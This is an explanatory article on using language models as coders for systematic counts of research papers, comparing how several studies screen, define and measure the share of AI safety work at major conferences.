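# Using language models to code research papers for claims about AI safety and capabilities

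## How a set of papers becomes a percentage

Coding means assigning labels to texts according to written rules. Political scientists code speeches, sociologists code interviews, and medical researchers code clinical trials for a systematic review, which is a literature review that follows a preset protocol for searching, selecting and coding studies. The person who assigns the labels is the coder, and the written rules are the codebook. Researchers have now used large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, as coders for the literature about AI itself. They ask how many papers deal with AI safety, how many authors report the settings of the models they tested, or how many studies find that a model treats patients differently by race. The result is usually a field-level claim, which is a statement about a whole literature based on many coded papers, most often a percentage or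 a trend.

Hand coding is slow. According to *Accelerating Clinical Evidence Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2024), a systematic review in medicine takes five experts and 67.3 weeks on average. Researchers who wanted to cover more papers turned to keyword lists, which become outdated as terminology changes, and then to trained classifiers, smaller models that learn a category from many labelled examples. Prompted language models need far fewer examples. For *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* (2024), Aiken, Dunham and colleagues at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, wrote two prompts for Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and labelled papers by hand only to develop the prompts and test the result. The labels now cost very little. Haman (2026) found in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* that several models could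 code 50,000 short posts for between about $1 and $5. Checking the labels is still slow, because people have to read the papers.

### The five steps

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) studies how AI safety research treats racial harm. It reports how many papers remained after each step, so its process is easy to follow.

Silva first collected the titles and abstracts of main-track papers accepted at ten conferences between 2020 and 2025 (four conferences in machine learning, three in language processing and three in AI ethics). Of these 69,344 papers, 54 had no usable abstract. The other 69,290 form the corpus, which is the denominator for the study's main percentages. Silva excluded workshop papers, journal articles and preprints (papers posted online before peer review).

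The next step is screening, which decides which papers to keep for detailed coding. A cheap model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, read each title and abstract and put the paper in one of four classes: AI safety, AI ethics, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. Safety meant work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and ethics meant work on harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. The model kept 3,172 safety papers and 5,202 ethics papers, 12.1% of the corpus. Silva told it to keep doubtful cases, because a later pass can remove a wrongly kept paper but nobody rechecks the dropped ones. Screening cut the cost by about 81% compared with running the detailed prompt on every paper.

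Some researchers filter papers by keyword before giving them to the model. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) started from 102,329 conference papers, kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms, and had a language model judge the matches, which left 6,442 papers. Keyword filtering takes even less compute, but it excludes any paper that uses none of the listed words.

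The third step is coding. In Silva's study, a related model read the kept papers again with a prompt of about 4,100 words. For each paper it recorded, among other things, the kind of evidence used, whether the abstract mentions harm to people, and how central the safety or ethics concern was, on a scale from 1 (a side note) to 3 (the primary goal). The study excluded papers that scored 1. This second reading removed almost a third of the safety papers and almost a fifth of the ethics papers, leaving 2,182 and 4,226 respectively.

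Once the labels are counted, the percentage depends on the denominator. Those 2,182 safety papers are 3.1% of the corpus and 34% of the papers that remained after coding, and either figure could appear in an abstract as "the share of safety papers". Silva divides by all accepted papers in each year because the conferences were growing. The number of safety papers rose 38-fold between 2020 and 2025, but the number of accepted papers nearly tripled, so the share rose about 13-fold, from 0.5% to 6.4%.

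The last step is to state the result in words. For 2025, a careful statement would be that 6.4% of main-track papers at ten conferences, judging by title and abstract, had the safety of highly capable AI as a main or equal goal. "Safety is 6.4% of AI research" is easier to remember, but the count doesn't support such a broad claim.

### Four kinds of claim

Field-level claims come in four kinds, and they ask different things of the coder.

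A topic share is the proportion of papers about some subject, like the 6.4% above. The coder has to decide what each paper is mainly about, and the title and abstract are often enough to tell.

A practice share is the proportion of papers whose authors do or report a certain thing. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited papers that test language models on applied tasks in fields such as medicine, law and coding, and found that only 18.4% state when the authors ran the test. Abstracts rarely include such details, so they calculated the percentage from the 4,757 papers whose full text they could process, about a quarter of the 18,574 in their corpus. The percentage measures only reporting, since every test has a date, whether or not the paper states it.

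People also still work out by hand what share of papers follow a practice. *Bias Evaluation in Medical Applications of Large Language Models* (Gupta, Rao and colleagues, 2026) found 278 studies that checked a medical language model for bias and 757 otherwise eligible studies that did not, so roughly 27% checked.

A finding share is the proportion of studies whose results point a certain way, and it is the kind of claim readers most easily take too far. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reports that 22 of 24 studies, or 91.7%, found bias. The review included only studies that tested for bias, which are a minority of the field by Gupta and colleagues' figures, and Omar and colleagues warn that studies with negative results are less likely to be published. The 91.7% therefore describes published studies that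 tested for bias, and is not an estimate of how many medical models are biased.

Deciding what a study found is also harder than deciding what it is about. The review's own summary table lists four of the 24 studies as finding no bias or minimal bias, so a reader using the table would count 20 of 24, or 83%, as finding bias.

A percentage may also count something other than papers. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*, report that models outperformed humans in 33% of 1,046 head-to-head comparisons. The review covers 4,609 studies, so this figure does not mean that models outperformed humans in a third of the studies.

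A trend follows one of these shares over time. The survey *LLLMs* (2025), for example, reports that research on the limitations of language models grew to more than 30% of all language-model papers by 2025. If a coder makes the same mistakes every year, the rise in percentage points stays roughly right, but the rise as a multiple can be badly wrong. Silva's screened share, before the second reading removed the doubtful papers, was about 1.5 to 2 points above the final share in every year. Both shares rose by about six points. But a rise from 0.5% to 6.4% is 13-fold, while adding 1.5 points to each end gives a rise from 2.0% to 7.9%, which is fourfold.

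### Measuring the coder

Haman defines a language-model coder as a specific model version together with its prompt and its sampling settings, which control how much randomness goes into an answer. Changing any of these creates a different coder, whose error rates nobody has measured yet.

The codebook becomes part of the prompt. A traditional codebook has pages of definitions, examples and decision rules, and the rules for boundary cases are especially important. For example, Silva's codebook counts research on privacy-preserving learning as ethics, but counts attacks that extract data from a large language model as safety. The instruction to keep a paper when in doubt is a tie-break, which is also a standard part of a codebook.

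To test a coder, researchers compare its labels with reference labels, which are human labels they treat as correct for the test. Human coders make mistakes and disagree, so a common method is to have two people label the same papers independently and then settle their differences. Gringras and Salahshoor labeled 231 reference papers this way themselves, but a language model settled their disagreements under Gringras's direction, so the reference labels were not entirely human.

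Suppose now that a corpus holds 100 papers, that 20 of them truly have some label, and that a model codes all 100.

| | Truly has the label | Truly lacks the label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model assigns the label | 18 | 8 | 26 |
| Model does not assign it | 2 | 72 | 74 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The model finds 18 of the 20 papers that truly have the label, and this share, 90%, is its sensitivity, also called recall. It correctly leaves 72 of the 80 papers that truly lack the label unlabelled, and this share, also 90%, is its specificity. Raw agreement, the share of all papers on which the model's labels match the reference labels, is 90% too.

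Suppose 20 of 100 papers should get a label, and a model makes the wrong decision on 10% of the papers that should get it and 10% of those that shouldn't. It will miss 2 of the 20 and wrongly label 8 of the other 80, so the reported share will be 26% instead of 20%. The two kinds of mistake would cancel only if they were equal in number. The problem is much worse for rare labels. If only 2 papers in 100 should get the label, the same error rates would give a reported share of nearly 12%. When both error rates are known, researchers can calculate the true share from the reported one.

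Real coders are not much more accurate than the one in the table. Chen and colleagues used GPT-5 to select studies for their review and tested it against human reviewers. It had a sensitivity of 0.911, a specificity of 0.921 and a kappa of 0.820, according to Gringras and Salahshoor. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two coders beyond what chance would produce, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

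Some studies report precision instead of specificity. Precision is the share of labelled papers that truly have the label, which is 18 of 26 in the table. Aiken and colleagues give a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 1.0 for papers on language model development, and 0.86 and 0.73 for papers on chip design and fabrication. If those rates hold across their whole corpus, the same model's count is about 14% too high for the first topic and about 15% too low for the second.

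### Three ways to be wrong

A percentage can be based on the wrong papers, the wrong definition or the wrong labels, and fixing one of these faults does not fix the others.

The collecting stage can let in ineligible papers or miss eligible ones. Gringras and Salahshoor drew a random sample of 9,379 records that their keyword search had not returned and ran them through the same model. About 3.6% were eligible, which implies that the search missed some 4,800 papers and found only about 60% of the eligible papers in the two topic areas they checked. How much this matters depends on whether the missing papers differ from the others. Here they were mostly similar, though more of them tested ChatGPT and fewer tested GPT-4.

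A search can also find every paper it was meant to find and still not cover the papers the reader has in mind. Gringras and Salahshoor found that 18.4% of papers gave test dates, and they compare this with an earlier audit by Ko and colleagues, in which 50.9% of 159 medical papers did. The earlier audit covered only journals in the top tenth of their field. Both percentages depend on which journals were searched, so neither describes the literature as a whole.

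A wrong definition is harder to notice, because the coder may be following the codebook correctly. Silva matched 4,317 papers with the earlier classification by Roytburg and Miller. Of the 1,882 that they had classified as safety, Silva's screen classified 27% the same way, mainly because their category includes robustness and similar work that Silva classifies as reliability. Coding more papers by hand would not resolve this difference, since human coders would need a codebook too. Readers can only find the definition and decide whether it fits the claim.

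Labels are wrong when the coder departs from the codebook, as in the eight false alarms and two misses in the table. Often most of the mistakes are of the same kind. Silva had a second model recode a sample of papers and then read every paper on which the two models disagreed. This check found four mistakes by the study's model on whether an abstract names Black communities, and all four were papers it had missed. The model tended to overlook abstracts that only imply the community, with a phrase such as "dark-skinned patients". Silva therefore treats the total of 77 papers naming Black communities as a lower bound. Silva also acknowledges that the check could not catch mistakes both models made, because nobody read the papers on which they agreed.

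The confidence interval for a percentage usually accounts for sampling error but not for the model's classification errors. Silva reports that 11.3% of safety papers mention harm to people, with a 95% interval of 10.0% to 12.7%, and states that this interval leaves out classification error. Coding ten times as many papers with the same model and prompt would make the interval much narrower, but it would not remove any bias caused by misclassification.

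## Choosing the papers and how much of each the model reads

Before a model labels papers, researchers must decide where to collect them, how to narrow the collection to a manageable size, and how much of each paper the model will read. A more accurate model can't make up for poor choices here, because it never reads the papers or passages they exclude.

### Where the papers come from

Silva collected conference papers, as did Roytburg and Miller. Proceedings are convenient for counting because they list every accepted paper, and the total gives a denominator. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints from arXiv, the server where many AI researchers post their work. Preprints have not passed peer review, and many later appear at a conference and would count twice. Roytburg and Miller were also studying who writes papers with whom, and any rule for picking a subset of arXiv would have shaped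 the coauthor network they wanted to measure.

Studies also differ in what they count as conference papers. Roytburg and Miller included archival workshop papers, demos and Findings papers, which language-processing conferences publish outside their main programme. Silva excluded all of these, along with the tracks for datasets and benchmarks. Many tests of dangerous model behavior are benchmarks, so excluding those tracks may well remove a good deal of safety work. Roytburg and Miller had no 2025 papers from NeurIPS or ICML, two of the largest machine learning conferences, because the official anthologies did not yet include them. In Silva's corpus, 8,616 of the 20,160 papers from 2025 come from those two conferences.

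Conference samples also miss work that researchers publish elsewhere. Of Silva's 2,182 safety papers, from six years and ten conferences, only 28 deal with control of untrusted models, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations or biological risk. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a yearly catalogue that includes preprints, company reports and forum posts, lists 13 outputs on evaluating deception, 13 on evaluating autonomy, 7 on scheming and 6 on weapons of mass destruction, all from about one year. The two sources sort topics differently and some of the catalogued work may reach a conference later, so the counts are only roughly comparable. Silva describes the 28 as the field's peer-reviewed output, which is much smaller than the total work on these risks.

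The source of the papers can change a trend too. *LLLMs* covers 18,578 conference papers, mostly in language processing, and 227,257 preprints. Research on the limitations of language models grew more than 12-fold in the conference set and 28-fold in the preprints. The mix of topics stayed fairly stable at the conferences, so a sample of conference papers alone would show little of the shift toward security, alignment and hallucination that appears in the preprints. Part of the difference may come from the dates, since the preprints run to March 2025 and the conference papers stop in 2024.

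Researchers who count journal articles often rely on OpenAlex, a free index of scholarly works, but many of its entries have no abstract for a model to read. According to *Tracing the Flow of Knowledge From Science to Technology Using Deep Learning* (2025), 45.5% of all works in the May 2024 version had no English abstract. Some of these were not articles but tables of contents or advertisements. But abstracts from Elsevier and Springer Nature journals were also missing unless the article was open access, so a count based on abstracts can miss more papers from some publishers than from others. The conference studies had much less trouble, although Roytburg and Miller, who gathered abstracts from three databases, still lacked them for 5% of NeurIPS papers.

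### Filtering by keyword

Roytburg and Miller compiled their keyword lists by hand from the headings and introductions of survey papers on AI safety and AI ethics, and had two graduate researchers review the lists. Some terms are specific, such as "corrigibility", which means that an AI system accepts correction. Others, such as "testing", "validation" and "transparency", are common in papers on many subjects. Keyword matching cut the 102,329 papers to 11,831. Gemini 2.5 Flash then screened the matches in batches of eight and kept 6,442.

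Roytburg and Miller tested the keyword lists on 225 papers with known labels: 75 on safety, 75 on ethics and 75 unrelated papers from NeurIPS. The keywords caught 90.7% of the safety papers (68 of 75) and 80% of the ethics papers (60 of 75). But their false positive rates were 41.3% for safety and 56% for ethics, so Roytburg and Miller added the language model as a second filter.

The sensitivity figures are probably too high. Roytburg and Miller sampled the test papers from the same surveys that supplied the keywords, and a paper that a survey cites is likely to share the survey's vocabulary. Papers with unusual wording, which a keyword list tends to miss, will therefore be rare in the sample.

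The false positive rates can't be accurate for the filter as it ran on the corpus. If the ethics terms matched 56% of unrelated papers, more than 50,000 papers would have passed, but only 11,831 did. At NeurIPS, where the unrelated test papers came from, 13% of papers passed. Roytburg and Miller may have counted safety papers that matched ethics terms, and ethics papers that matched safety terms, as false positives. But then most safety papers would have to match ethics terms, and fewer than one in ten papers in the final set matched both lists.

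The difference in sensitivity, 90.7% for safety and 80% for ethics, affects any comparison of the two fields. The final set has 2,874 papers that matched only safety terms and 2,959 that matched only ethics terms, a 3% lead for ethics. Dividing each count by its sensitivity gives roughly 3,170 and 3,700, a 17% lead. This correction is rough because each sensitivity comes from only 75 papers and is probably too high.

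The filter also behaved differently from venue to venue:

| Source | Papers | Matched a keyword | Kept by the model | Share of matches kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR (machine learning) | 10,599 | 613 | 602 | 98% |
| ICML (machine learning) | 7,979 | 449 | 406 | 90% |
| NeurIPS (machine learning) | 15,407 | 1,970 | 1,038 | 53% |
| ACL Anthology (language processing) | 52,604 | 6,174 | 2,156 | 35% |
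| FAccT (AI ethics) | 890 | 843 | 814 | 97% |

The same keywords matched NeurIPS papers more than twice as often as ICLR papers, and the model rejected almost half of the NeurIPS matches but almost none of the ICLR matches. The two conferences publish similar research, so these differences are surprising. The matching may have worked differently on the two sets of records, in which case some ICLR safety papers are missing.

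Roytburg and Miller also checked 120 of the model's decisions by hand and agreed with most of them. But all 120 papers had already matched a keyword, so this check can't show which relevant papers the keywords missed.

For *LLLMs*, researchers had a program build the keyword list. They started with 50 papers about language models and 50 about other subjects, extracted key phrases from all of them, and kept the phrases that were much more typical of the language-model papers. They repeated this, adding 100 papers to each group each time, until they had used every paper. The resulting 90 keywords left 64,110 papers for a model to judge. This method involves less guesswork than writing a list by hand, but the researchers still chose the seed terms, such as "LLM", that they searched for to form the starting groups. The 445 test papers they coded by hand all came from papers that had passed the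 keyword filter.

A keyword search can't distinguish papers that use something from papers that only discuss it. *When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) studies how many scientists use AI as a research method. Earlier studies had counted papers with AI terms in the title or abstract, which lumps together people who use AI, people who develop it and people who criticize it. Castro-Torres and colleagues instead had a model copy out the sentences in each abstract that describe the method, then decide from those sentences alone whether the method involved AI.

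### Screening with a cheap model

Silva did not use keywords to select papers, because "alignment" can refer to human values or to overlaying two images, and "bias" can be social or statistical. The first screen kept 8,374 of the 69,290 papers, and a more detailed second pass confirmed 6,408 of them.

The two-stage procedure saves 81%, mostly because few papers reach the second pass. Coding every paper in detail would take 69,290 long calls to the model, but the kept papers need only 8,374, or 12.1% as many. The whole procedure costs about 19% of the full price, so the screen must account for the other 7% or so. If every detailed call costs about the same, a screening call costs roughly a fourteenth as much. This fits the settings, since the screening model answered without a reasoning step, while the second pass used a longer prompt and allowed reasoning.

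The instruction to keep doubtful papers seems to have worked. Silva's second model repeated the screening on 400 papers and disagreed with the study's screen on 30 of them. Silva read those 30 and judged that the screen was wrong on 18. It should have dropped all 18, which included papers on statistical bias and game-theory papers that mentioned fairness only as an example. Silva found no wrongly dropped papers among the 30, but the sample contained only 200 of the 60,916 dropped papers.

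The second pass can remove a paper but can't change its class. If the screen files an ethics paper under safety, the coding model may record that another class would fit better, but Silva keeps the original class. The split between safety and ethics therefore depends on the cheaper screening model, and the more careful coding model affects only whether a paper is confirmed.

Without an instruction like Silva's, a model tends to handle uncertainty differently from a human screener. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026) compared the two on reviews in software engineering. In a review of expert judgment in estimating how much work a software project will take, the model excluded an effort estimation paper whose title and abstract didn't mention expert judgment, while the human screeners kept it in case the full paper was relevant. The models also excluded papers on people disengaging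 from projects because the abstracts never used the words "contribution" or "participation". They also made the opposite error, keeping doctoral symposium papers that people had recognized from small cues and excluded. Abstracts in AI safety vary in wording just as much, so a researcher who writes "exclude if the criterion is not met" in a prompt should expect the model to exclude papers whose abstracts don't mention the criterion.

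### Papers that the search never returns

A screen can only cover papers that somebody has collected. The clearest example in AI safety is from 2024, when GPT-4o was a leading model.

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) is a count of the safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Delaney, Guest and Williams wrote it for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, partly to help funders find neglected topics. They looked for links to papers on the companies' websites and searched arXiv for papers with certain safety terms in the title and a first author from one of the companies. After reading the results, they kept 80 papers and sorted them into categories. The largest was "enhancing human feedback" with 31 papers, followed by mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings,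 with 19. An error in their code wrongly excluded some papers from the first version, and they issued a correction in September 2024.

A month later, Stein-Perlman (2024, *IAPS*) shared the report on the forum LessWrong. Arthur Conmy, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, checked the project's data file for his team's work and commented that it "misses ~half" of the team's interpretability output from the period. He also pointed out two papers that the file wrongly labelled as interpretability.

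Oscar Delaney replied that the wrong labels came from GPT-4o, and that both papers had ended up in other categories after people reviewed them. He asked for the missing papers, and Conmy listed three, plus two blog posts he thought comparable to posts Delaney's team had counted for Anthropic. Conmy also named two papers that would qualify if the team defined interpretability as broadly as it had defined human feedback. Delaney answered that neither search had found most of these papers because they had no search term in the title and no link on the company's website. He accepted this as a limitation but declined to add the papers, because adding them for only one company would make the comparison inconsistent. For blog posts, he said, his team had counted whatever a company called a paper on its own site.

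Delaney had a good reason for not adding the missing papers. If a member of one team supplies its missing papers and nobody does the same for other topics, the corrected table will favor that team. Adding Conmy's three papers would raise interpretability from 24% of the total to 27%, and adding all five would raise it to 28%, but nobody knows how many papers on human feedback or robustness the same search missed. Missing papers are a bigger problem for comparisons between companies, where omitting half of one team's output could change the results.

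GPT-4o is now an old model, and a current one would probably make fewer labelling mistakes. It would still have missed these papers if it had received the same list, because the search had already left them out. Stein-Perlman noted that counting papers ignores their quality and sometimes misses valuable work that nobody wrote up as a paper. Delaney and colleagues also warned that companies may keep safety research private for commercial or security reasons.

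For the *Shallow review*, Arb Research collected much more widely. The team took every arXiv paper with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract, all papers by about 120 known safety researchers, all posts on the Alignment Forum, the AI posts on LessWrong, and several people's reading lists. Including known researchers' papers helps find the kind of paper Conmy reported, whose title doesn't show that it is about safety. The word search also brought in biology papers about lining up genetic sequences, because they use the word "alignment".

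The team had more than 3,000 links, which a language model filtered and sorted by topic. The results had what the team calls "systematic omissions", and people then went through the links again by hand after a deliberately loose model filter. About 800 links made it into the review. The team also checked with many of the research groups that seemed to have published nothing that year, and asked 50 safety researchers to look over the draft. Some errors still got through. A reader commented that three entries for one organization had working links but invented titles, and that a critique listed beside them didn't exist. A program that copies titles directly from the linked page would prevent invented titles.

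Researchers can also find papers through citations. A newcomer to the field, posting on LessWrong, asked Claude for as many AI safety papers as it could find and got about 350. The newcomer then collected every paper that cited at least three of these, about 8,000, and had Claude read the roughly 3,000 that it confidently classified as AI safety. This method doesn't depend on titles, but it favors the topics of the first 350 papers and misses most blog posts, which seldom appear in citation databases. Commenters named whole sites that the collection had missed or only partly covered.

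### Abstract or full text

Most of these counts are based on titles and abstracts. *LLLMs* used them because every venue supplies them, while introductions and related-work sections differ in structure, add noise and cost more to process. The abstract seems to matter most for screening. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested older models such as GPT-4o on selecting papers for software engineering reviews. Adding the title or the authors' keywords to the abstract changed performance by less than one percentage point, while giving the models only the title and keywords lowered it by 5.55 points.

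How much the full text would add depends on the label. Authors nearly always name their main topic in the abstract, but they often leave out tools and procedures, so a count of those based on abstracts can be too low. Castro-Torres and colleagues, who were counting the use of a research method, checked their results by having a model code about 348,000 full articles from the journal PLOS ONE. They report that the results were consistent with those from abstracts.

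Reading only abstracts can also inflate a count. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) used a detector called Pangram to find computer science papers that a language model had written. Of 430 papers that Pangram flagged from the title and abstract, it flagged only 57.9% again when given the full text. The paper argues that abstracts may overstate the use of language models but will rarely miss a fully generated paper, since its abstract would be generated too. It doesn't report the same test for papers with unflagged abstracts, so the 57.9% doesn't measure how many papers the abstracts missed.

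A label that records whether authors mention something falls in between. Silva's finding that 11.3% of safety papers mention harm to people applies only to their abstracts. A paper may discuss such harm for two pages and leave it out of the abstract. Silva acknowledges this and describes the figures as what each field chooses to put forward. That is a reasonable thing to measure, as long as nobody reads 11.3% as the share of safety researchers who consider harm to people.

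Having a model read every paper in full requires much more text processing and doesn't always improve the results. *Affinage* (2026) describes a system that summarizes what the literature reports about individual genes. When its developers switched from abstracts to full papers, the system extracted 16.2% more findings but processed about 15 times as much text at that stage. A judging model then compared the final summaries and rated the full-text version better 20 times and the abstract version better 24 times, with 33 ties. The extra findings would matter for a count of findings, but they did little to improve an overview.

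The length of full papers can also be a problem for the coder. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025) found that most of the weakest models did better with abstracts alone, one of them by 24.8%, while the strongest usually did better with full papers, with DeepSeek R1 gaining 4.8%. The models tested date from early 2025 or before. Current models handle long documents much better, so length is now a weaker reason to avoid full text.

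Changing how much of each paper the model reads can also change which papers score highest. *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model scored the quality of health and life science articles. Scores were generally higher when the model read the full text, and different kinds of article scored well, although earlier research had not found full-text scores to be more accurate. Someone who codes older papers from abstracts and newer ones from full text could therefore find a trend caused entirely by the change in input.

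One compromise is to read every abstract and save the full text for difficult cases. *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (2026) proposes this for peer review, where a model compares submissions in pairs to find those near the acceptance line. The correlation with human judgments was 0.04 to 0.10 higher with the full paper than with the abstract alone, and the researchers suggest using the full text only near the line. In a count of safety papers, the borderline cases would be those the screen kept with low confidence. Delaney and colleagues did this by hand, reading further only when the title and abstract left them unsure.

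Some labels, such as the test dates that Gringras and Salahshoor looked for, require the full text, which is often unavailable. The *Affinage* developers could retrieve only about 46% of the papers they wanted, largely because of paywalls. Papers that are free to read may differ from the rest. Researchers can get some idea of the difference with little effort by coding the abstracts of both groups and comparing the labels.

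## Defining the categories: three counts of AI safety research

After collecting papers, researchers must define what counts as AI safety, and there is no standard definition. Three recent counts cover many of the same conferences and use language models to code the papers, but each has its own definition.

Silva defines AI safety research narrowly, as "aligning, interpreting, or securing highly capable systems" against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. By this definition, safety research rose from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 (34 papers) to 6.4% in 2025 (1,282 papers).

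*How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a post on LessWrong, introduces the AI Safety Research Tracker, which covers papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019. Its developers had the model DeepSeek V4 Flash read each title and abstract and choose one of four classes, including a safety class they described as "frontier & misalignment". The model put 2,328 of 55,794 papers (4.2%) in the safety class. The yearly share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, although the 2026 figure leaves out NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place.

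Roytburg and Miller used a broader definition. Their prompt describes AI safety as the challenge of ensuring that advanced systems "are robust, reliable, and behave as intended", and lists robustness and interpretability among the topics to include. They reported paper counts but not percentages. The 2,874 papers that matched only their safety keywords make up 2.8% of the 102,329 they collected, and adding the 609 that matched both safety and ethics keywords brings this to 3.4%.

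| | Silva | The Tracker | Roytburg and Miller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety means | Aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems | Frontier AI and misalignment | Making advanced systems robust, reliable and well behaved |
| Reliability and explainability | Mostly a separate class | A separate class | Part of safety |
| Conferences | 10, main tracks only | 3 | 12, with workshops |
| Years | 2020–2025 | 2019–2026 | 2020–2025, without NeurIPS and ICML 2025 |
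| Safety papers | 2,182 | 2,328 | 2,874 |
| Share of all papers | 3.1% | 4.2% | 2.8% |

The broadest definition has the lowest share, so the percentages don't show which definition is broader. More than half of Roytburg and Miller's papers come from the archive of language-processing conferences, including workshops. Their keyword filter also removed most papers before they reached the model, and the missing NeurIPS and ICML papers come from a year when safety's share was high.

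Silva's yearly shares and the Tracker's are much closer to each other.

| Year | Silva, ten conferences | The Tracker, three conferences |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| 2021–2022 | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 6.4% | 6.1% |

This agreement is weaker evidence for the definition than it looks, because similar models working from similar codebooks should give similar answers whether or not the definition is good. Both studies used DeepSeek models and sorted papers into four classes with almost the same names. Their samples also overlap in source. About 59% of Silva's papers come from the Tracker's three conferences, and the two studies have the same number of papers from those conferences for 2020, 2022 and 2023.

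Even so, the Tracker's developers report 25-fold growth, while Silva reports 13-fold growth. The 25-fold figure covers 2019 to 2026, and the Tracker has only nine safety papers for 2019. Between 2020 and 2025, the years both studies cover, the Tracker's share rose about ninefold.

The Tracker and Silva also count different papers, despite their similar totals. In the Tracker, adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to fool a model) was the largest safety topic from 2020 to 2022. In Silva's count, more than half of the 2020 safety papers were about interpretability and related work. Silva files the robustness of narrow vision models under reliability, which probably explains some of this difference. Across all years, the Tracker has 298 papers on adversarial robustness and Silva has 127, although Silva covered more conferences. The Tracker's extra year, 2026, accounts for part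 of that gap.

### The same papers under two codebooks

Measuring how much the definition matters requires applying two codebooks to the same papers, not comparing totals from different sets. Silva did this by matching titles with Roytburg and Miller's data. Of their 5,446 papers from conferences Silva also covered, 4,317 matched.

| Roytburg and Miller's label | Papers | Silva's label: safety | Reliability | General machine learning | Ethics |
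|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1,882 | 27.3% | 31.0% | 32.1% | 9.6% |
| Ethics | 2,091 | 4.7% | 4.5% | 9.6% | 81.1% |
| Explainability | 344 | 19.2% | 44.5% | 18.0% | 18.3% |

The two codebooks largely match on ethics but differ on most of the papers that Roytburg and Miller's data label as safety. Of the 4,317 papers in this set, 1,882 are safety papers by Roytburg and Miller's labels and about 680 are by Silva's, including some that Roytburg and Miller labeled as ethics or explainability. Silva's labels here come from the first screen, which keeps doubtful papers, so the final count would be lower.

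The 31% that went to reliability follow from the definitions, since Roytburg and Miller include robustness, uncertainty and verification and Silva doesn't. The 32% that went to general machine learning are harder to explain. Silva says these papers use safety vocabulary in another sense, as in "conservative" reinforcement learning, where an algorithm avoids actions that its training data don't cover. But Roytburg and Miller prompted their model to ignore keywords and judge the core focus. One model or the other may therefore have miscoded some of these 600 or so papers, and a person would have to read a sample to estimate how many.

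Silva's comparison also uses slightly different labels from Roytburg and Miller's published counts. Roytburg and Miller split papers into safety, ethics and mixed by counting keyword matches, whereas Silva's comparison has an explainability category and no mixed one.

The broader definition missed some papers that the narrower one included. Silva's final count has 900 safety papers from before 2025, but at most 680 of them appear in the matched set, so at least 220 are missing. Some may be missing because their titles failed to match, but the keyword filter is the more likely reason for most of them.

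Silva reports that the two studies overlapped most at the ethics conferences. Silva's screen classified more than 95% of the matched papers at FAccT and AIES as ethics or safety, compared with 37% at NeurIPS. Papers at ethics conferences are nearly always about ethics or safety under any definition, so definitions matter most at the large general conferences, which also supply most of the papers.

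Roytburg and Miller had good reason to trust their labels. Two people checked 120 decisions by hand, 40 from each of three conferences. They report a Cohen's kappa of 0.925 between the two people, and of 0.91 and 0.94 between each person and the model.

These figures are probably raw agreement, since Roytburg and Miller list 111, 109 and 113 beside them, and dividing those by 120 gives 0.925, 0.91 and 0.94. If about half of the 120 papers belonged in the set, the real kappas would be about 0.85, 0.82 and 0.88, which are still high.

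But the test covered only whether to keep a paper, not whether the paper was about safety or ethics. The human judges also applied the same definition as the model, so their agreement shows that they and the model understood it in the same way. It doesn't show that the definition is right, because the two models that Silva compared also mostly agreed under a much narrower one. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that a different taxonomy could give different numbers.

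### How much each boundary changes the share

Silva published the number of papers on each safety topic, so a reader can add or remove a topic and recalculate the share. Three topics affect the share most, and researchers disagree about whether each one counts as safety research.

Interpretability is the largest category in Silva's safety class, with 761 papers (35%). Silva's definition refers to highly capable systems, but a separate rule includes any interpretability work that gives general insight into how models reason, even if the models are toys. Reading "highly capable" literally would exclude many of these papers.

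Whether research on attacks against models counts as safety depends on the definition. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, define safety as avoiding harmful outcomes in non-adversarial settings, where nobody is trying to make the system fail. By that definition, papers about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules, would belong to security. Silva counts 422 papers on red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and 127 on adversarial robustness.

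Bias is the most contested topic. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology tracks AI safety research in its Research Almanac. It defines safety research as work that helps AI systems do their intended job in the real world "with minimal adverse side effects", and it includes work on undesired bias. ETO reasons that nobody should assume developers intend something illegal or widely condemned, so a credit-scoring system that discriminates by race isn't performing its intended function. Silva, the Tracker's developers, and Roytburg and Miller all put bias under ethics instead.

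| Change to Silva's definition | Safety papers | Share of 69,290 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,182 | 3.1% |
| Leave out interpretability | 1,421 | 2.1% |
| Leave out red-teaming and adversarial robustness | 1,633 | 2.4% |
| Add fairness and discrimination | 3,960 | 5.7% |
| Keep only control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations and biorisk | 28 | 0.04% |

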